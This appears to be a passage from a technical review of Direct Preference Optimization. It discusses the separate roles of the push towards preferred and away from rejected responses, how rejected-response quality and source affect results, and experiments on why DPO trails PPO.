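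*What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates what each side of a pair contributes to the DPO gradient. Positive learning is the push along $g_w$, and negative learning is the push away from $g_l$. Both keep DPO's usual weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

Their method, which a 2026 revision calls endpoint probing, works backwards from the end of training. They train a model, collect its answers to a set of prompts, and return to earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint they ask whether a small step on one half of the loss would make those final answers more likely. If $g_{\text{end}}$ is the average gradient of the final answers' log-probabilities, the scores are

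$$S_w = \mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-m)\; g_{\text{end}} \cdot g_w\big], \qquad S_l = -\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-m)\; g_{\text{end}} \cdot g_l\big]$$

Their sum is the score for DPO as a whole. This score is the first-order formula for the change in an unseen response, applied to the model's final answers. A positive score means that a step moves the model towards the answers it eventually gave, which need not be good.

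Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia-2.8B, trained on UltraFeedback and probed with prompts from HH-RLHF. DPO as a whole always had a positive score, but its two halves changed roles:

| Stage of training | Push towards preferred responses | Push against rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before about step 3,500 | Towards the final answers | Away from them |
| Steps 3,500 to 5,500 | Towards | Towards |
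| After about step 5,500 | Away | Towards |

Wang and colleagues tested one explanation, that the gradient on the rejected side grows until it dominates, and found that the preferred side had the larger gradient throughout the run. They measured gradients with respect to the parameters, so the result counts directly against the claim that the rejected response always gets the larger update. The measurement covers one model and leaves out batches with extreme gradients. They suspect instead that the model begins to overfit the preferred responses, while negative learning moves probability towards other likely answers.

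They then tested whether the half of the update that pointed away from the final answers was harmful. In one run they removed the push against rejected responses for the first 3,000 steps. In another they continued from step 6,000 without the push towards preferred responses. Both changes lowered the win rate against the supervised starting model. The push against rejected responses was therefore useful even early in training, when it seemed to work against the outcome, and the push towards preferred responses helped keep the model from deteriorating late in training. Removing half of the loss also changes the size of the update, so the change in direction may not account for the whole drop.

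Adjusting the balance between positive and negative learning worked better than removing either. Wang and colleagues' controlled DPO emphasises positive learning early in training and negative learning later. With Qwen3-1.7B, several such schedules won between 84 and 88 per cent of comparisons with the supervised model, while DPO won 72 per cent. With Llama3-8B, they won 70 to 78 per cent, while DPO won 67 per cent. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain. In earlier tests with Pythia, results from two of three schedules also declined markedly late in training, when negative learning dominated. The results favour varying the strength of the push against rejected responses over training, but do not support weakening it permanently.

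### Does the quality of the rejected response matter?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* approaches the question through the data. Suppose that the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

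The formula by itself treats the two sides alike, since halving $\pi_l$ for some response has the same effect as doubling $\pi_w$. It also allows a model to do better on average than its preferred data, although the paper concludes that the preferred responses set a ceiling on the model's quality. If 60 per cent of the preferred responses are good, compared with half of the rejected responses and half of the reference model's, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives a good response 98 per cent of the time. Supervised training on the preferred responses would train the model to give one 60 per cent of the time, so a model can learn more from comparing two imperfect samples than from imitating the better one.

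The experiments do show a strong asymmetry. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from worst to best. They then held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7 per cent:

| Quality of the side that varies | Preferred side varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected side varies, preferred is the best |
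|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Better preferred responses raised the win rate by almost 11 points, whereas worse rejected responses raised it by about 3. A wider quality gap within each pair explains little of this. Better preferred responses still added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held nearly constant, while widening the gap without changing the preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

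All of these runs pushed the rejected responses down, so they suggest that the quality of those responses matters little but don't show whether the push itself matters. Continued supervised training on the best responses, without this push, reached 35.8 per cent. This was within the range of the DPO runs that used the same preferred responses, so the push added almost nothing on this test. It may have helped with instruction following, where the supervised model scored 74.1 and those DPO runs scored 76.0 to 77.4, and with truthfulness, where the supervised model scored 57.1 and the DPO runs scored 58.6 to 62.2.

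In one situation the push should nearly vanish. If the rejected responses are random samples from the current model, their gradients cancel on average:

$$\sum_y P(y)\,g_y = \sum_y \nabla_\theta P(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

As long as the pair weights stay close to 0.5, only supervised training on the preferred responses remains. The next term in the approximation penalizes moving away from the reference model. A model trained this way scored 37.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 per cent from supervised training.

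### Where useful rejected responses come from

A model's own mistakes seem the natural thing to push down. If it fails on a prompt with probability $f$, the identity above implies that

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[g_y \mid \text{failure}] = \frac{1-f}{f}\;\mathbb{E}[g_y \mid \text{success}]$$

Pushing down the model's failures is then the same, on average, as pushing up its successes, but only while the failures are sampled from the current policy. As the policy changes, a fixed set of old failures no longer represents what it gets wrong.

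Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested fixed sets of failures from several sources. They first trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on correct programs written by GPT-4o. DPO followed on 24,248 further prompts, again with a correct GPT-4o program as the preferred answer. Each rejected program failed at least one test, and only its source varied. As a control, the researchers continued supervised training on the preferred programs alone. The table gives the average percentage of sampled programs that passed the tests, on 5,000 new problems:

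| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Supervised only | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| DPO, failures from the model itself | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO, failures from its original version | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| DPO, failures from the best smaller model | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| DPO, gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |

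Pushing down the probability of their own failed programs made the 7B and 14B models lose some of what they had already learned. Using failures from a model as small as 0.5B parameters instead improved them more than supervised training did. Since the preferred programs were correct and the same in every run, this is the clearest evidence that the push can either help or harm. The harm was mainly to reliability, as the share of problems the models solved at least once in four attempts stayed about the same or rose slightly compared with supervised training.

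Training can suppress gibberish without limit. When gibberish was the rejected response, its implicit reward fell further than that of any real program in the comparison, yet the results were almost the same as for supervised training, apart from a one-point gain for the 7B model. A collapse in the rejected response's probability is therefore neither harmful nor useful in itself.

Rejected responses worked better when they had some relation to the task. Failed programs reassigned to the wrong prompts still beat gibberish for every model, as did the same programs with their tokens shuffled. For the 72B model, gibberish gave 65.2 per cent, shuffled programs 65.7, reassigned programs 66.4 and correctly matched programs 67.5.

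Cai and colleagues argue that a model's own failures are often near misses, which share too much with the correct answer. To support this, they took eight candidate failures per prompt from each source and compared selections that were less likely under the 14B model with selections that were more likely. They matched the selections for length and share of tests passed. The less likely failures gave better results for every source. With failures from the 1.5B model, accuracy was 63.1 per cent for the less likely selection and 61.9 per cent for the more likely one.

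This finding concerns a different range of probability from Ren and Sutherland's finding that unlikely rejected responses cause squeezing, so the two don't necessarily conflict. In the 1.5-billion-parameter case, the typical token probability was about 0.61 in the less likely failures and 0.79 in the more likely ones, while Mouiche and Bahi's gate only begins to act strongly near 0.10. Moderately unlikely failures may be the most useful, although Cai and colleagues' gibberish result suggests that even very unlikely ones can be harmless.

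The parameter gradients offer a possible mechanism, since near misses should overlap strongly with correct programs. But Cai and colleagues found that neither the reward margins nor the likelihood curves predicted which source would work best, so monitoring likelihood displacement alone would not have identified the best data.

### Does the imbalance explain the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning?

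PPO has outperformed DPO in several comparisons, including Yan and colleagues' tests on poems and slogans. Tajwar and colleagues point out that the two methods should find the same best policy given complete data and unlimited computation. Any real gap must then come from limited data or from how training proceeds. Gradient imbalance may be one cause, but PPO also differs from DPO in sampling new responses and using a separate reward model. The reward model lets PPO learn from responses outside the original pairs, which could make up for poor coverage.

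The evidence is strongest for sampling. Tajwar and colleagues kept the algorithm and the reward model fixed and varied how old the sampled responses were. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely produced, PPO learned faster from fresher samples. When the reward favoured responses of typical length, freshness hardly mattered. In tests with AlpacaFarm and a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fresher samples helped both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression. Reward-weighted regression never pushes down a response's probability, so its improvement can't come from a better balance between preferred and rejected responses.

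On-policy data can also help DPO without any change to the loss. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, adding 10 per cent on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent when the preferred responses were good, and from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent when they were poor. Cai and colleagues' results show that training on a model's own output doesn't always help. Their pairs used only the student's stored failures, while PPO keeps drawing new responses and learns from the successes too.

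Training DPO on fresh samples doesn't make it behave like PPO. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with an online version of DPO, in which a reward model ranked two new responses to each prompt. Positive and negative learning changed roles much as they did with a fixed dataset. Throughout PPO training, positive learning led towards the final answers and negative learning led away from them. The online model won 62 per cent of comparisons with its supervised starting point, against 72 per cent for ordinary DPO. But its learning rate was a hundred times lower, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

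The evidence on the reward model and coverage is less direct. A reward model makes fresh samples easy to score, so experiments with fresh samples usually test the reward model and fresh sampling together. Coverage matters in theory because a dataset without excellent responses gives DPO no direct training signal to favour them. When Tajwar and colleagues skewed the training data towards short responses, PPO's advantage from fresh sampling grew, which suggests that sampling and coverage interact.

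Wang and colleagues did find one sign of instability specific to DPO. Batches with extreme gradients were more frequent than under PPO and had a stronger influence on the measured direction of training. A few unusual pairs, long responses or an overly large $g_l$ could each cause an extreme gradient, and the size of the combined gradient isn't enough to identify the cause.

Separating the explanations would require changing one thing at a time:

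| Explanation | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy sampling | Stored or fresh responses | Loss and reward model | Fresh samples close the gap |
| Separate reward model | Labels from a reward model or from DPO's implicit reward | Responses and loss | The reward model's labels close the gap |
| Coverage | Add the kinds of response that are missing | Loss, source of labels and number of pairs | Stored data then work as well as fresh samples |
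| Gradient imbalance | Rescale $g_w$ and $g_l$ to equal length | Responses, labels and step size | Rescaled DPO catches up with PPO |

The last experiment is the most important test of the imbalance explanation. Existing corrections come close to this test, but they often also change the step size or the effective β, and AdaDPO's mixed benchmark results make a large effect unlikely. If imbalance were the main cause of the gap between DPO and PPO, DPO should stay behind even when both learn from the same fresh responses and the same reward model, and rescaling the two gradients should remove most of the gap.
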